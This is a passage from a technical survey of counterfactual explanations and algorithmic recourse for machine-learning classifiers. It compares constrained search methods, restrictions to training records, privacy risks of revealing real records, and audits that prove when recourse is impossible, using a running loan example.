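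For linear models, *ElliCE* solves a convex problem, so a properly run search converges to the nearest counterfactual. For neural networks, the search may instead stop at a local optimum. Decision trees are unsuitable because their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Projection can also be used without gradients. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that classify a record from labelled examples supplied with it, without any training for the task. The search method may have access only to the model's decision, so it works by trial and error. It repeatedly picks a small group of features, tries changes to them and becomes more likely to pick features that have worked well. Before each trial, it projects the candidate onto the permitted set, so no candidate it tests changes a fixed feature or moves a one-way feature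 in the wrong direction.

The decision itself has no such protection. Dong and colleagues minimise

(0 if the model gives the wanted decision, otherwise 1) + λ · cost

Any change whose weighted cost exceeds 1 scores worse than changing nothing, even if it would produce the wanted decision. The search also has a limited number of trials. On a diabetes dataset, it achieved the wanted decision in 71% of cases with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and in every case with TabPFN-2.5, a model made for tables. The researchers attribute the lower rates to noisier decisions by some models. Focusing the search on small groups of features took between a third and a half as many trials as searching over all features.

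Moving features back one at a time stops working when a rule links them. Suppose again that each $5,000 of extra salary takes a year and the applicant can wait at most one year. A step of the search leads to a salary of $40,000 at age 40. Raising the age to 42 satisfies the linked rule but exceeds the limit of 41. Moving the age back to 41 breaks the linked rule again, so the two repairs alternate forever. The nearest permitted point has a salary of $35,000 and an age of 41, so the salary has to change too. A small quadratic program can find this point if all the rules are linear, but the search then has to solve one after every step.

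Projection can also prevent the search from changing discrete features. If the search moves home ownership from 0 to 0.1, projection onto the permitted values puts it back to 0. The same happens after every small step, so the applicant remains a renter no matter how much the bank values ownership. IF–THEN rules also divide the permitted set into separate regions, such as one with the applicant's current education and another with more education and a higher age. Projection selects the nearest region, which may not contain the best counterfactual.

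To keep the search from getting stuck, *ElliCE* replaces each category with probabilities that sum to 1. The search adjusts these probabilities along with the numerical features, draws actual categories from them and tests the resulting records. Every record it tests therefore has proper categories, but the search may miss the nearest suitable record.

### Penalties in learned generators

Some methods add the rules to the quantity that the search minimises. For a feature that may only rise, Mahajan and colleagues use what is known as a hinge penalty:

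p · max(0, s − x)

The penalty term is zero when the counterfactual value x is at least the source value s, and it grows in proportion to any fall below s, at a rate set by the weight p. It has a usable gradient and can be added to any other objective, which makes it convenient for training neural networks.

Mahajan and colleagues train a generator, a network that takes a person's record and outputs a counterfactual, to keep the total of the distance, the penalty for a wrong decision and the hinge penalties low. A new applicant then needs only one quick pass through the network instead of a separate search. Training can be slow. For FCx, the generator of Markou and colleagues, the reported time per pass through the data implies about 36 minutes of training for Adult and 2.7 hours for a larger census dataset.

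A finite penalty does not guarantee the rule, even with a perfect search. In the loan tree, suppose that an applicant must lose d years of age to reach leaf A, while the salary rise in leaf B costs 1.5. Becoming younger costs d/5 plus a penalty of pd, so the penalty only works if

p > 1.5/d − 0.2

For the 40-year-old, this is the threshold of 0.175 from the earlier example, so a weight of 1 is more than enough. An applicant aged 37 with the same finances would have to lose only one year. With a weight of 1, that change scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, less than the salary rise, so the search returns a counterfactual in which the applicant is a year younger. Preventing this takes a weight above 1.3. If the bank records age in tenths of a year, the weight must be above 14.8 for an applicant aged 36.1. As d shrinks, the required weight grows without limit. If an applicant has ruled out every permitted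 route to approval, a search that must produce the wanted decision returns a forbidden answer whatever the weight.

A generator is trained to lower the average loss over many people, so it can still violate the constraints for some of them if removing those violations would make the results worse for others. The penalty also applies only during training, so nothing checks for violations when the generator later produces a counterfactual for someone new.

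FCx guarantees that immutable features stay unchanged, because it copies them from the source record before the classifier assesses the candidate. It enforces the one-way and linked rules only through penalties, and 75% to 95% of its counterfactuals obeyed them, depending on the dataset. Markou and colleagues' description of FCx as "guaranteeing feasibility" therefore does not hold for these rules. FCx could also guarantee the one-way rule for age if the network output only a nonnegative increase, which the program then added to the source age. No setting of the weights could then lower the age.

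Linked rules are harder to express as penalties. Mahajan and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts one feature from the other, require it to slope in the right direction and penalise departures from it. For education and age, the line describes how the two vary together across the population but does not set a minimum number of years for a degree.

They also handle rules that nobody can write down by having people label a batch of generated counterfactuals as feasible or infeasible. Further training then moves the generator's output towards the feasible ones and away from the rest. To test this on the Adult data, the researchers replaced the human judges with a rule that age may not decrease. After 100 labels, nearly 80% of the counterfactuals obeyed the rule.

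Weights on the distance are weaker still. *Model-Based Counterfactual Explanations Incorporating Feature Space Attributes for Tabular Data* (Sumiya and Shouno, 2024) trains a generator whose loss multiplies each feature's change by an adjustable weight. A high weight discourages changes to a feature but cannot freeze it, and it discourages rises and falls equally. The generator replaces each category with the average outcome for people in that category, then converts the result back to the nearest category. This conversion always gives a legitimate category but may alter the decision. The paper also counts a counterfactual as valid if it raises the predicted probability at all, so an applicant whose chance of approval goes from 20% to 25% counts as a success despite still being refused.

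### Generating first and filtering afterwards

The simplest method applies the constraints after the search. A program generates a batch of counterfactuals without the constraints, then discards any that break a rule or fail to receive the wanted decision, so those that remain are certain to obey the rules. This works with any model and with any rule that a program can check, including linked rules, IF–THEN rules and lists of categories.

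Filtering after the search can remove every counterfactual found. If a program lists the five nearest counterfactuals for the loan applicant without applying the age rule, all five may lie in leaf A, at ages of 36 or slightly less. The filter then removes all five, although a salary rise would have secured the loan. An empty result therefore does not show that the applicant has no options.

The number of proposals needed depends on how often the generator satisfies the constraints by chance. If each proposal has an independent probability q of passing, the chance that all n fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. At the rates that Sabu and colleagues measured for DiCE (43.1% on Adult and 0.4% on German Credit), ten proposals would all fail 0.4% of the time on Adult and 96% on German Credit. German Credit would need about 750 proposals for a 95% chance that at least one passes. The real number could well be higher,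 since proposals for the same person tend to resemble each other.

Feature Tweaking would have failed such a filter every time, because its counterfactuals never had proper types and ranges in the tests by Karimi and colleagues. In a separate test, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada let it treat categories as ordinary numbers, then rounded the results. The rounded counterfactuals received the desired decision for only 28% of people in the Adult data and 22% in a credit dataset, while leaf-by-leaf search on the same trees succeeded for everyone.

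Filtering is more useful as a final check on other methods. Running the model once more and testing each rule takes almost no time. This catches counterfactuals that break a rule because the generator's penalty was too weak, and those that no longer get the desired decision after rounding. If a counterfactual fails the check, the program can switch to a slower method whose results are guaranteed to pass.

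The table compares the methods. The timings come from different datasets and computers, so only large differences are meaningful. The timings from 2020 and 2021 are historical.

| Method | Constraints guaranteed | Optimality | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaf by leaf with the median formula | separable rules and categories | exact for trees with single-feature tests | up to 140 milliseconds per person (2021) |
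| Leaf by leaf with a linear, quadratic or mixed-integer solver | separable and linear linked rules; categories and IF–THEN rules with 0/1 variables | exact for single trees, including oblique ones | 2 to 810 milliseconds per person (2021) |
| Logic solver (MACE) | any rule that the formula can express | within ε of the minimum, with a proven lower bound | seconds to about two minutes for trees and forests, over 12 hours for some small neural networks (2020) |
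| Gradient search with masking and projection | frozen features, ranges and one-way rules | exact for convex problems, otherwise no guarantee | 0.25 to 112 seconds for a whole batch of people (*ElliCE*) |
| Trial and error with projection | frozen features, ranges and one-way rules | no guarantee, and may miss the wanted decision | depends on how quickly the model answers each trial |
| Penalties in a learned generator | none through the penalty; frozen features if copied from the source | no guarantee | minutes to hours of training, then one pass per person |
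| Generate and filter | every rule that a program can check, if anything survives | best of the surviving proposals only | depends on how many proposals it takes |

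## Restricting the search to training instances

The methods described so far can return an input that no real person has ever had. A discrete-set constraint prevents this by requiring the counterfactual to be one of a list of known instances, usually the model's training data. The search then needs no solver:

1. Take the stored records to which the model gives the wanted decision.
2. Discard those that break a constraint.
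3. Compute the cost of each remaining record and return the cheapest.

Without other constraints, a search among training instances returns the "nearest unlike neighbour", which *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines as the closest training point with a different prediction. Google's What-If Tool, an interactive program for exploring a trained model, finds counterfactuals this way.

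Suppose the bank has three records on file that its tree approves:

| Record (salary, debt, age) | Leaf | Cost | If age may not fall | If salary is also capped at 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52, 10, 44 | B | 3.4 | cheapest | excluded |
| 41, 1, 47 | C | 4.7 | allowed | excluded |
| 33, 12, 29 | A | 2.5 | excluded | excluded |

With no other constraints, the search among training instances returns the 29-year-old's record, at a distance of 2.5, while a free search, which may return any input, finds an answer at 0.8. If age may not decrease, the closest record is the 44-year-old's at 3.4, compared with 1.5 for the free search. Adding the salary cap rules out both remaining records, although the applicant could still get the loan by repaying debt, a change with a distance of 2.0.

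Much of the cost of a stored record comes from differences that don't affect the decision. Leaf B requires only $15,000 more salary than the applicant earns. The 44-year-old earns $7,000 more than leaf B requires, owes $2,000 less than the applicant and is four years older. These extra differences add 1.9 to the cost, and an applicant who sees only the record cannot tell which differences mattered.

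### The model's prediction or the true label

Each training record has a true class and a class predicted by the model, and the two can differ. In their 2021 paper on trees, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada describe a search among records whose true class is the target, but their experiment uses records that the tree assigns to the target class. Using the predicted class is correct, because a counterfactual has to change the model's decision.

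Suppose the bank's file also contains a 41-year-old with a salary of 31 and a debt of 12 who repaid a loan in full. The true label is "good borrower", but the tree would reject this person. A search by true label would return this record at a cost of 0.3, and an applicant who matched it exactly would be rejected again. We can tell from the cost that the record is not a valid counterfactual, since every valid one in this example has a cost of at least 0.8.

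Such mistakes may be more frequent than the model's overall error rate, which was about 14% for the oblique tree on the Adult data. A good borrower whom the model rejects lies on the same side of the decision boundary as the rejected applicant, so such borrowers are likely to be among the training instances nearest to the applicant.

Using predictions also makes more records available. Schleich and Zhang allow GeCo's database to include past customers whom the model has scored, even if their loan outcomes are unknown.

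Some methods search only the training records that the model classifies correctly. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, start from the nearest such record in the other class. They argue that the model's predictions are better justified around these records, and that a model retrained on the same data is more likely to agree with them. The What-If Tool does not have this requirement. For a lender, the requirement excludes every past applicant who was refused, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

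### The distance to the nearest record

Karimi and colleagues compared the nearest record with the answers from their logic solver, MACE, which come within a set accuracy of the true minimum. The table gives the average reduction in distance from using MACE, with distance measured by the total size of the changes and the solver at its finest accuracy:

| Model | Adult | Credit-card customers | COMPAS |
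| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 81% | 96% | 5% |
| Random forest | 82% | 97% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | 93% | 82% | 6% |
| Neural network | 93% | 96% | 3% |

On COMPAS, the nearest record is almost as close as the best possible answer. The dataset describes 5,278 people by five features, and only the number of prior offences is numerical, so most realistic combinations of values occur in the data. Adult has 12 features and the credit-card data has 14, including amounts of money that rarely repeat, so a close match on every feature is unlikely even with tens of thousands of records.

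Stored records also differ from the source in more features than generated counterfactuals do. On the credit-card data, Schleich and Zhang found that the nearest record differed in 3.97 features on average, while GeCo's counterfactuals differed in 1.27. Part of this gap arises because GeCo is designed to change few features.

### How frozen features empty the list

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada searched the training and test records of several datasets for counterfactual explanations, while freezing more and more features. They took 20 source instances from each class and compared the results with those of their exact search on the same oblique trees. The exact search found a counterfactual every time.

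| Dataset | Frozen features | Cases with an answer among the records | Average squared distance, records | Average squared distance, exact search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | none | 100% | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| | 1 of 9 | 77% | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| | 2 of 9 | 17% | 1.61 | 0.52 |
| Letters | none | 100% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| | 4 of 16 | 19% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| | 10 of 16 | 0% | – | 0.20 |
| Adult | none | 100% | 34,000 | 2.40 |
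| | race, sex | 100% | 16 million | 2.45 |
| | race, sex, marital status | 100% | 19 million | 2.49 |

The share of cases with an answer collapses because a frozen feature must match exactly. If a proportion p of the records has the required value, and the features are independent, then freezing k features leaves about

N · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

of the N records with the wanted decision. The letters dataset describes images of capital letters by 16 whole numbers from 0 to 15, and each letter has about 770 records. If all 16 values were equally common, four frozen features would leave 770/16⁴, or about 0.01 records. The real success rate of 19% is higher because some values are much more common than others. For a truly continuous feature, such as an income recorded to the cent, p is close to zero, and freezing that one feature can remove every record.

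One-way rules exclude far fewer records than freezing features does. For a person in the middle of the range, a rule that a feature may not fall excludes about half of the records. Three such rules would leave roughly 1,250 of 10,000 approved records, whereas freezing three features with 50 equally common values each would leave an average of 0.08. In the loan example, two records remain if age may not fall, but none remain if age is frozen at 40. A search that isn't restricted to training records finds a counterfactual at a distance of 1.5 under either rule.

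Adult stayed at 100% because the researchers froze only categorical features. Race, sex and marital status have at most 70 combinations, and the dataset has about 45,000 people. The distances are very large because capital gains are in dollars and apparently not rescaled. The sharp rise in distance after the first feature was frozen probably comes from a few people with very large distances, since the standard deviation is about three times the mean.

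In the same experiment, freezing sex and marital status on German Credit left no counterfactual for any applicant. A shortage of records doesn't easily explain this, because these features fill only four 0/1 columns, so many of the 1,000 applicants must share the same values. A fault in the experiment is more likely.

Even when some training records satisfy the constraint, the nearest of them can be much farther away. For a random forest on Adult, Karimi and colleagues found that 92% of people had a different age from their nearest record, compared with 20% for MACE's counterfactuals. Freezing age more than tripled the distance to the nearest record for those people. Averaged over all 500 people, the distance rose by about 226%, against 20% for MACE. Forbidding only a lower age raised it by about 33%, against less than 5% for MACE. Almost any stored record differs from the person in age,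 whether or not age affected the decision.

Schleich and Zhang tested a fuller set of rules on 5,000 people from Adult. Age and education could only rise, while sex, marital status and native country had to stay the same. The What-If Tool does not support such rules, so they wrote their own version of its search. It found no suitable record for 2.1% of people, or about 105. Their version of CERTIFAI, a genetic algorithm that they started from stored records, failed equally often because it had no suitable record to start from.

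One example is a 49-year-old woman with a school education who works 16 hours a week in a service job. No one in the data with a high predicted income satisfied all the rules for her, but GeCo found that a capital gain of $4,787 alone would change her prediction.

A simple fix is to replace the frozen features in every record with the applicant's own values and run the model again. With age frozen at 40, the three loan records become (52, 10, 40), (41, 1, 40) and (33, 12, 40). The tree approves the first two, and the closer one is at a distance of 2.6 from the applicant. This counterfactual keeps a real person's combination of salary and debt, although the full record is no longer a real person's.

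### Taking only part of a record

Between a free search and a search for whole records, there are several ways to take less from the data. The table applies them to the loan applicant, whose age may not fall:

| What must occur in the data | Cheapest answer (salary, debt, age) | Cost | Cost with salary capped at 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45, 12, 40 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Each value on its own | 52, 12, 40 or 30, 1, 40 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
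| The pair of salary and debt | 52, 10, 40 | 2.6 | none |
| The whole record | 52, 10, 44 | 3.4 | none |

GeCo takes every new value from its database. An analyst can also use the GROUP command to require that several features take a combination of values found there. Schleich and Zhang suggest grouping postcode with city, so that no counterfactual pairs a postcode with the wrong city, and education with income, which are correlated although neither determines the other. Grouping the 0/1 columns of a one-hot encoding also keeps the encoding valid, because only valid combinations occur in the data. GeCo samples common combinations more often than rare ones.

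Groups may not overlap, so an analyst who wants to tie education to income and income to occupation has to put all three into one group. Each merger brings the search closer to a search for whole records. Groups also contain no information about what a particular person can do, so rules such as "education may not fall" are still needed.

NICE copies values from one real neighbour. Brughmans and colleagues' method lists the features in which the source and the neighbour differ, then repeats these steps:

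1. Replace each listed feature in turn with the neighbour's value, which gives one candidate per feature.
2. Keep the candidate with the highest reward.
3. Stop if the model gives it the wanted decision. Otherwise, remove the copied feature from the list and continue.

If no earlier step finds a counterfactual, the last step produces the neighbour itself, which is a valid one. With m differing features, the method tests at most m(m + 1)/2 candidates. For the loan applicant under the age rule, the neighbour is the 44-year-old with a salary of 52. Copying the salary alone is enough, so the cost falls from 3.4 to 2.2.

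The reward can favour few changes, a short distance or plausibility. For few changes, the reward is the movement of the model's score towards the other class. For distance, NICE divides that movement by the distance added. For plausibility, it multiplies the movement by the fall in the error of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical records and is less accurate on unusual ones. This last formula is flawed because it gives a positive reward to a candidate that moves the score the wrong way and also becomes less plausible, since both factors are negative.

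Brughmans and colleagues tested four versions of NICE on 40 datasets and found that gains in plausibility came with greater distance or more changes. A mixture of two real records may be unrealistic, and they note that its autoencoder error can exceed that of both the source and the neighbour.

NICE is no longer guaranteed to find an answer when features are frozen. If the applicant's age is frozen only during copying, NICE still starts from the nearest record, the 29-year-old with a salary of 33. It can copy the salary but not the age, and the tree still rejects the result. Trying the next neighbour would have worked, because copying the 44-year-old's salary is enough.

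### Regions that contain a record

For forests, a search can use the records to choose where to look without copying their values. A forest has too many regions where the decision is constant to search them all. In forests of single-feature trees, the number passed a million with only a handful of trees. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, therefore search only the "live" regions, which each contain at least one record, so there are never more regions to search than records.

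The program runs every record through the forest in advance and stores the box around each one. For a new applicant, it intersects each box that has the desired decision with the permitted ranges, drops any empty intersections and uses the median formula to find the nearest point in each of the rest.

This search is never worse than a search among whole records that the forest places in the target class. Every such record lies in a live region, and the forest gives the same decision throughout that region. If the record satisfies the constraints, the nearest permitted point in the region is therefore at least as close as the record.

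The advantage of searching live regions over records grows when features are frozen. If salary is frozen, a record remains a candidate only if its salary equals the required value, whereas a region only needs a salary range that includes it. In the loan tree, the record in leaf C has a salary of 41, which exceeds the cap of 35, but the leaf also contains the point with a salary of 30 and a debt of 2. The live-region search would find the debt repayment at 2.0 that the record search missed.

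In the 2023 experiments with single-feature forests, the nearest record was between 1.09 and 27 times as far away as the live-region answer, with the largest gap on a dataset with 2,400 features. Restricting the search to live regions can also miss much closer answers. An exact solver found counterfactuals at 38% to 48% of the live-region distance on the two smallest datasets and at 9% on email spam, but it did not finish within 500 seconds on the other classification datasets. The live-region search took at most 1.3 seconds, even with 1,000 trees, but about two and a half minutes on MNIST with oblique trees.

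Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also expect live regions to give more realistic answers, because these regions lie where there are data. Whether they do depends on the size of the forest. With many fully grown trees, almost every live region contains a single record and stays close to it. With one tree, nearly every leaf contains training records, so the restriction excludes almost nothing and adds no realism.

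### Records that survive a new model

A real record can lose its approval when the bank retrains its model. *ElliCE* addresses this with a search among training records that adds a further filter. For a linear model with weights θ, it computes a worst-case score for every record x:

θ · x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

Here, ε sets how much worse an alternative model may fit the data than the trained model does, and H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The subtracted term is large where the data leave the weights uncertain. The method keeps the records whose worst-case score still meets the approval threshold and returns the nearest one. For neural networks, it applies the same formula to the last layer.

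The filter makes the answers more distant but more likely to stay valid. The researchers compared *ElliCE* with T:Rex, another method for robust counterfactuals, using a neural network on the HELOC data and restricting both methods to training records. *ElliCE*'s answers stayed valid under every alternative model in all three tests, at average distances of 3.5 to 5.1. T:Rex gave closer answers, at 2.8 to 3.1, but only 83% stayed valid after retraining with different random seeds, and at most 1% did in the two tests that altered the network's weights. *ElliCE*'s search of the training records took less than two seconds on each of five datasets.

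### What real records gain

The benefit is clearest with images. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada searched among actual MNIST images, they got recognisable digits of the target class, whereas a free search gave barely altered images. The average squared distance rose from 0.63 to 53.5, about the same as switching 53 pixels from black to white. Searching within live regions is a compromise between the two. In one example from the 2023 paper, it turned a 1 into a 4 by adding a horizontal stroke.

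An actual instance can be implausible, although Brughmans and colleagues call such instances plausible "by definition" for tabular data. For example, a record may contain a mistyped salary, and some HELOC records consist entirely of missing-value codes. Even a correct record shows only that somebody has that profile, and the applicant may have no way to reach it.

Plausible counterfactuals are not necessarily easier to learn from, either. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested this with a game in which novices chose plants to feed to imaginary aliens. Between rounds, players saw how a different choice would have produced a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw counterfactuals restricted to regions that the data support well. The first group learned better, though a later survey found no difference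 in how the groups rated the experience. Players had no prior knowledge of what alien food should look like, so the result may not carry over to loans, where people can recognise an absurd profile. The plausible counterfactuals were also generated rather than taken from stored records.

A search among records works with any model, because it needs only the model's decisions, which the bank can compute in advance. Its running time is also predictable, because it grows with the number of records and features. For neural networks on the Adult data, the search took Karimi and colleagues less than seven seconds per person, while MACE took hours. Poor code can remove this speed advantage. In Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's 2021 experiment, the constrained search through Adult took 2.7 to 4.3 seconds per person, longer than their exact search.

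Because it is fast, a record search is a useful first step even when the bank wants a closer counterfactual. Any record that passes proves that a counterfactual exists and sets an upper limit on the minimum cost. For the loan applicant under the age rule, that limit is 3.4. If no record passes, a counterfactual may still exist outside the file, so an auditor should not conclude that the applicant has no options.

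### Whose record the applicant sees

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly because such explanations would not expose other people's data. Returning a training instance removes this advantage, because the applicant receives a real customer's details. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations*, call the resulting threat an explanation linkage attack. In such an attack, someone who recognises a customer from the age, sex and town in an explanation also learns that customer's salary and debt. An attacker who can submit many made-up applications could collect many such records.

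Removing names does not prevent this, because a combination of ordinary features can identify a person. Goethals and colleagues propose k-anonymous counterfactuals, which give ranges wide enough to fit at least k people. Such ranges can include profiles that the model rejects. Suppose the bank replaces the 44-year-old's record with a salary of 40 to 55, a debt of 5 to 12 and an age of 40 to 50. The tree rejects everyone in these ranges who earns less than 45, so a third of the salary range does not lead to approval. Goethals and colleagues measure this with "pureness", the share of the described profiles that receive the wanted decision.

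The partial methods reveal less, though NICE still discloses the values it copies, and a GeCo group discloses a combination of values that belongs to at least one person. A live-region answer contains only the applicant's own values and the edges of a box, which come from the forest's thresholds. A bank that wants the realism of stored records can therefore use them to guide the search without disclosing the records themselves.

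## What to do when no counterfactual is found

A search may find no counterfactual because no permitted input receives the desired decision, or because such an input exists and the search missed it. In the first case someone has to change a constraint or the model, while in the second a better search is enough.

Most software does not report why it found no counterfactual. When DiCE fails, it reports that it found none and suggests trying other parameters. Kothari and colleagues point out that a practitioner then cannot tell whether the prediction is truly fixed, the search algorithm is weak, or there is a bug.

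### Loopholes and blindspots

Kothari and colleagues name two errors. A loophole is a proposal that breaks a constraint, and a blindspot is a failure to find an answer that exists. If the loan applicant's age cannot decrease, a proposal to change it to 36 is a loophole. Returning no result would be a blindspot, because a salary of 45 would win approval.

Loopholes are more harmful than blindspots because the applicant receives advice that looks normal, whereas a blindspot at least shows that something went wrong.

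To avoid both, a method must be able to return three answers: "yes" with a permitted change that works, "no" with a proof that none does, or "unknown". Most counterfactual searches can't prove a "no" because they don't examine every possibility.

### Listing every reachable point

Kothari and colleagues obtain such proofs from the reachable set, which contains every input a person could arrive at through permitted changes, whatever the model decides about it. They build and use it as follows:

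1. Write the constraints as a mixed-integer program and solve it for the smallest permitted change.
2. Add the resulting point to the list.
3. Add a condition that excludes this point, and solve the program again.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no other point is left.
5. Run the model on every point in the list. If it approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it rejects them all, the prediction is fixed.

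Only the last step uses the model, so an auditor can reuse the same list for any number of models without access to their internals. An unfinished list can prove that recourse exists but not that it doesn't. Auditors can therefore start with short lists for everyone and complete only those that contain no approved point.

The number of points grows exponentially with the number of features. The method reduces the solver's work by putting features in the same group only if a constraint links them, listing each group's values separately and then combining the lists. Suppose the loan applicant's age stays at 40, while the salary can be 30 to 35 and the debt 7 to 12, both in whole thousands. Six salaries and six debts give 36 points. The tree rejects all of them because each has an age above 36, a salary below 45 and a debt above 2.

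Kothari and colleagues illustrate fixed predictions with two yes/no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from 0 to 1 but not back:

| Applied before, aged 60 or over | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate model | Reachable points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 10 | 25 | approve | all four |
| (0,1) | 11 | 25 | approve | (0,1), (1,1) |
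| (1,0) | 12 | 25 | approve | (1,0), (1,1) |
| (1,1) | 27 | 15 | reject | (1,1) |

A person at (1,1) cannot reach any other point, so the 42 people there have no recourse, although 15 of them repaid. No model using these two features makes fewer errors. Approving everyone at (1,1) would replace 15 errors with 27 and lower accuracy from 68% to 60%.

An auditor can sometimes prove that recourse exists without running the model on any reachable point. If a model wrongly rejects a smaller share of the borrowers who repaid than the share who lie in the reachable set, it must approve at least one of those in the set. The points reachable from (1,0) contain 40 of the 90 borrowers who repaid, so any model that wrongly rejects fewer than 44% of them gives recourse to everyone at (1,0). For (1,1), the threshold is 15 out of 90, or 16.7%. The most accurate model wrongly rejects exactly that share, so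 the test is inconclusive for (1,1).

### What the HELOC audit found

Kothari and colleagues applied their method to 5,842 HELOC records, using only constraints meant to apply to everyone. With logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, 22.2% of rejected people had no recourse. With XGBoost, which builds many trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, 22.3% had none.

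They then ran DiCE on the people whom XGBoost had rejected. Their figures imply this breakdown:

| Result from DiCE | People with recourse | People without recourse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable proposal | 15.2% | – |
| Loophole | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| No proposal | 21.1% (blindspots) | 21.6% |

Of the rejected people, 42.1% received a loophole, and only about a fifth of those with recourse received a usable proposal. When DiCE returned no counterfactual, one existed about half the time.

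Incomplete constraints can also make recourse look more common than it is. Kothari and colleagues tested this on the logistic regression with Actionable Recourse, which searches linear models exactly but cannot handle linked rules. The last row comes from the reachable sets:

| Constraints enforced | Rejected people who appear to have recourse |
| --- | --- |
| Immutable features, whole numbers and valid values | 99.9% |
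| The same plus one-way rules | 85.9% |
| The same plus linked rules | 77.8% |

One-way rules (monotonicity) alone left 14% of rejected people without recourse, and linked rules added another 8%. Yet according to the paper's main text, infeasibility arises only under more complex constraints, and recourse appeared feasible for about 99% with monotonicity and integrality enforced. The detailed results give that 99% figure only without the one-way rules.

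An audit's results depend on which features the auditor freezes. The HELOC audit froze the external risk estimate, although paying down debt would normally change such a score. A parallel audit of German Credit froze the amount and length of the loan, which an applicant may be able to renegotiate. Some predictions classed as fixed in these audits may therefore be changeable in practice. Dong and colleagues describe the same difficulty with limits on each feature, since loose limits allow unrealistic changes and tight ones lead auditors to conclude too soon that recourse is impossible. Where people disagree about a constraint, Kothari and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with only the constraints that everyone accepts. A prediction that is still fixed under those constraints will remain fixed if any of the disputed ones are added.

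### Continuous features and whole groups

The reachable-set method works only for discrete features and for rules whose effects are certain, so Kothari and colleagues had to divide continuous features into ranges. This limit matters little for a single decision tree, because the leaf-by-leaf search can prove that no counterfactual exists even when features are continuous. None exists if the permitted ranges don't overlap with any approving leaf.

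For other models, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, replace the complete list with random samples. They draw permitted changes at random, add any uncertain side effects and run the model on the results. Suppose the model rejects all n samples. With an error rate of α, an auditor can then claim that fewer than a share τ of the reachable points win approval, provided that

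n > log α / log(1 − τ)

With α = 0.05, this takes 29 samples for τ = 10% and 299 for τ = 1%.

This certificate only puts an upper limit on the share of changes that would work, so some may still exist. If one change in a thousand would win approval, 299 samples would miss all such changes 74% of the time, and an applicant needs only one. Sampling is therefore better suited to comparing models than to telling a person that nothing can be done.

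Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, instead prove statements about whole groups, including people who are not in the data. Their method covers linear models and rests on Farkas' lemma, by which a set of linear conditions on continuous variables has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction. The bank's linear rule from earlier, salary − 3 · debt ≥ 40, provides an example. If the salary is at most 35 and the debt at least 0, adding the first limit to three times the second gives

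salary − 3 · debt ≤ 35

which contradicts the required 40. The two limits and their weights, 1 and 3, are a complete proof that anyone can check by hand.

Lawless and colleagues compared their method with checks of individual records for 155 groups in the HELOC data, each defined by features that cannot change. Judging by the training records, everyone appeared to have recourse in 91.6% of the groups, but this was true of only 54.2%. In the other 37.4%, the checks missed possible applicants with fixed predictions. (The paper calls these cases "blindspots" too, although here the checks miss people without recourse rather than recourse that exists.) The new method took less than five seconds on average.

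They also audited a public scoring system that Pennsylvania developed to predict reoffending. The audit required the scoring rule but no data. Two groups defined by age and sex could never receive a low-risk score. According to Cheon and colleagues, the system predicted that every male defendant under 21 would reoffend, regardless of criminal history, and periodic outside audits had missed this.

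### Checking the proposal

For the final check on a proposal, Kothari and colleagues provide a small mixed-integer program that decides whether the proposed point is reachable, including when features are continuous. Checking by eye is unreliable because in the HELOC audit, about 27% of people received a proposal that changed at least five features at once, and many of the violations came from links between features.

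A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists two scores for a set of counterfactuals, the share that satisfy all constraints and the average number of constraints each one satisfies. The second gives partial credit, which may help a developer but doesn't help an applicant, who can't carry out a proposal that violates even one constraint.

If the search finds no counterfactual, the next step is an exact method or, where none is practical, a different search. A good heuristic may miss very little. In *CERBO*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) used an exact program to check whether rejected people had recourse under the tree ensembles that their method had trained. Within a fixed effort budget, 79% had recourse, and a heuristic search found it for 77%. A faster certifier found it for only 57%, so its failure to find recourse did not show that none existed.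 The exact program took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds per person, which is fast enough to run whenever the heuristic fails.

### Finding the constraints that clash

Once a proof shows that no answer exists, the applicant needs to know which constraints are responsible. Suppose that age must be at least 40, salary at most 35 and debt at least 7. Together these block approval, but dropping any one of them restores an answer:

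| Constraint dropped | Nearest counterfactual (salary, debt, age) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age at least 40 | 30, 12, 36 | 0.8 |
| Salary at most 35 | 45, 12, 40 | 1.5 |
| Debt at least 7 | 30, 2, 40 | 2.0 |

Such a set is called a minimal conflict. *Why Not?* (2026), a paper on mission planning, describes a simple way to extract one from a longer list. The program removes each constraint in turn and searches again. If there is still no answer, the constraint was not needed for the conflict and stays out. If an answer appears, the program puts the constraint back. After one pass through the list, the remaining constraints form a minimal conflict. The search must find an answer whenever one exists, because a missed answer would make the program discard a constraint that the conflict needs.

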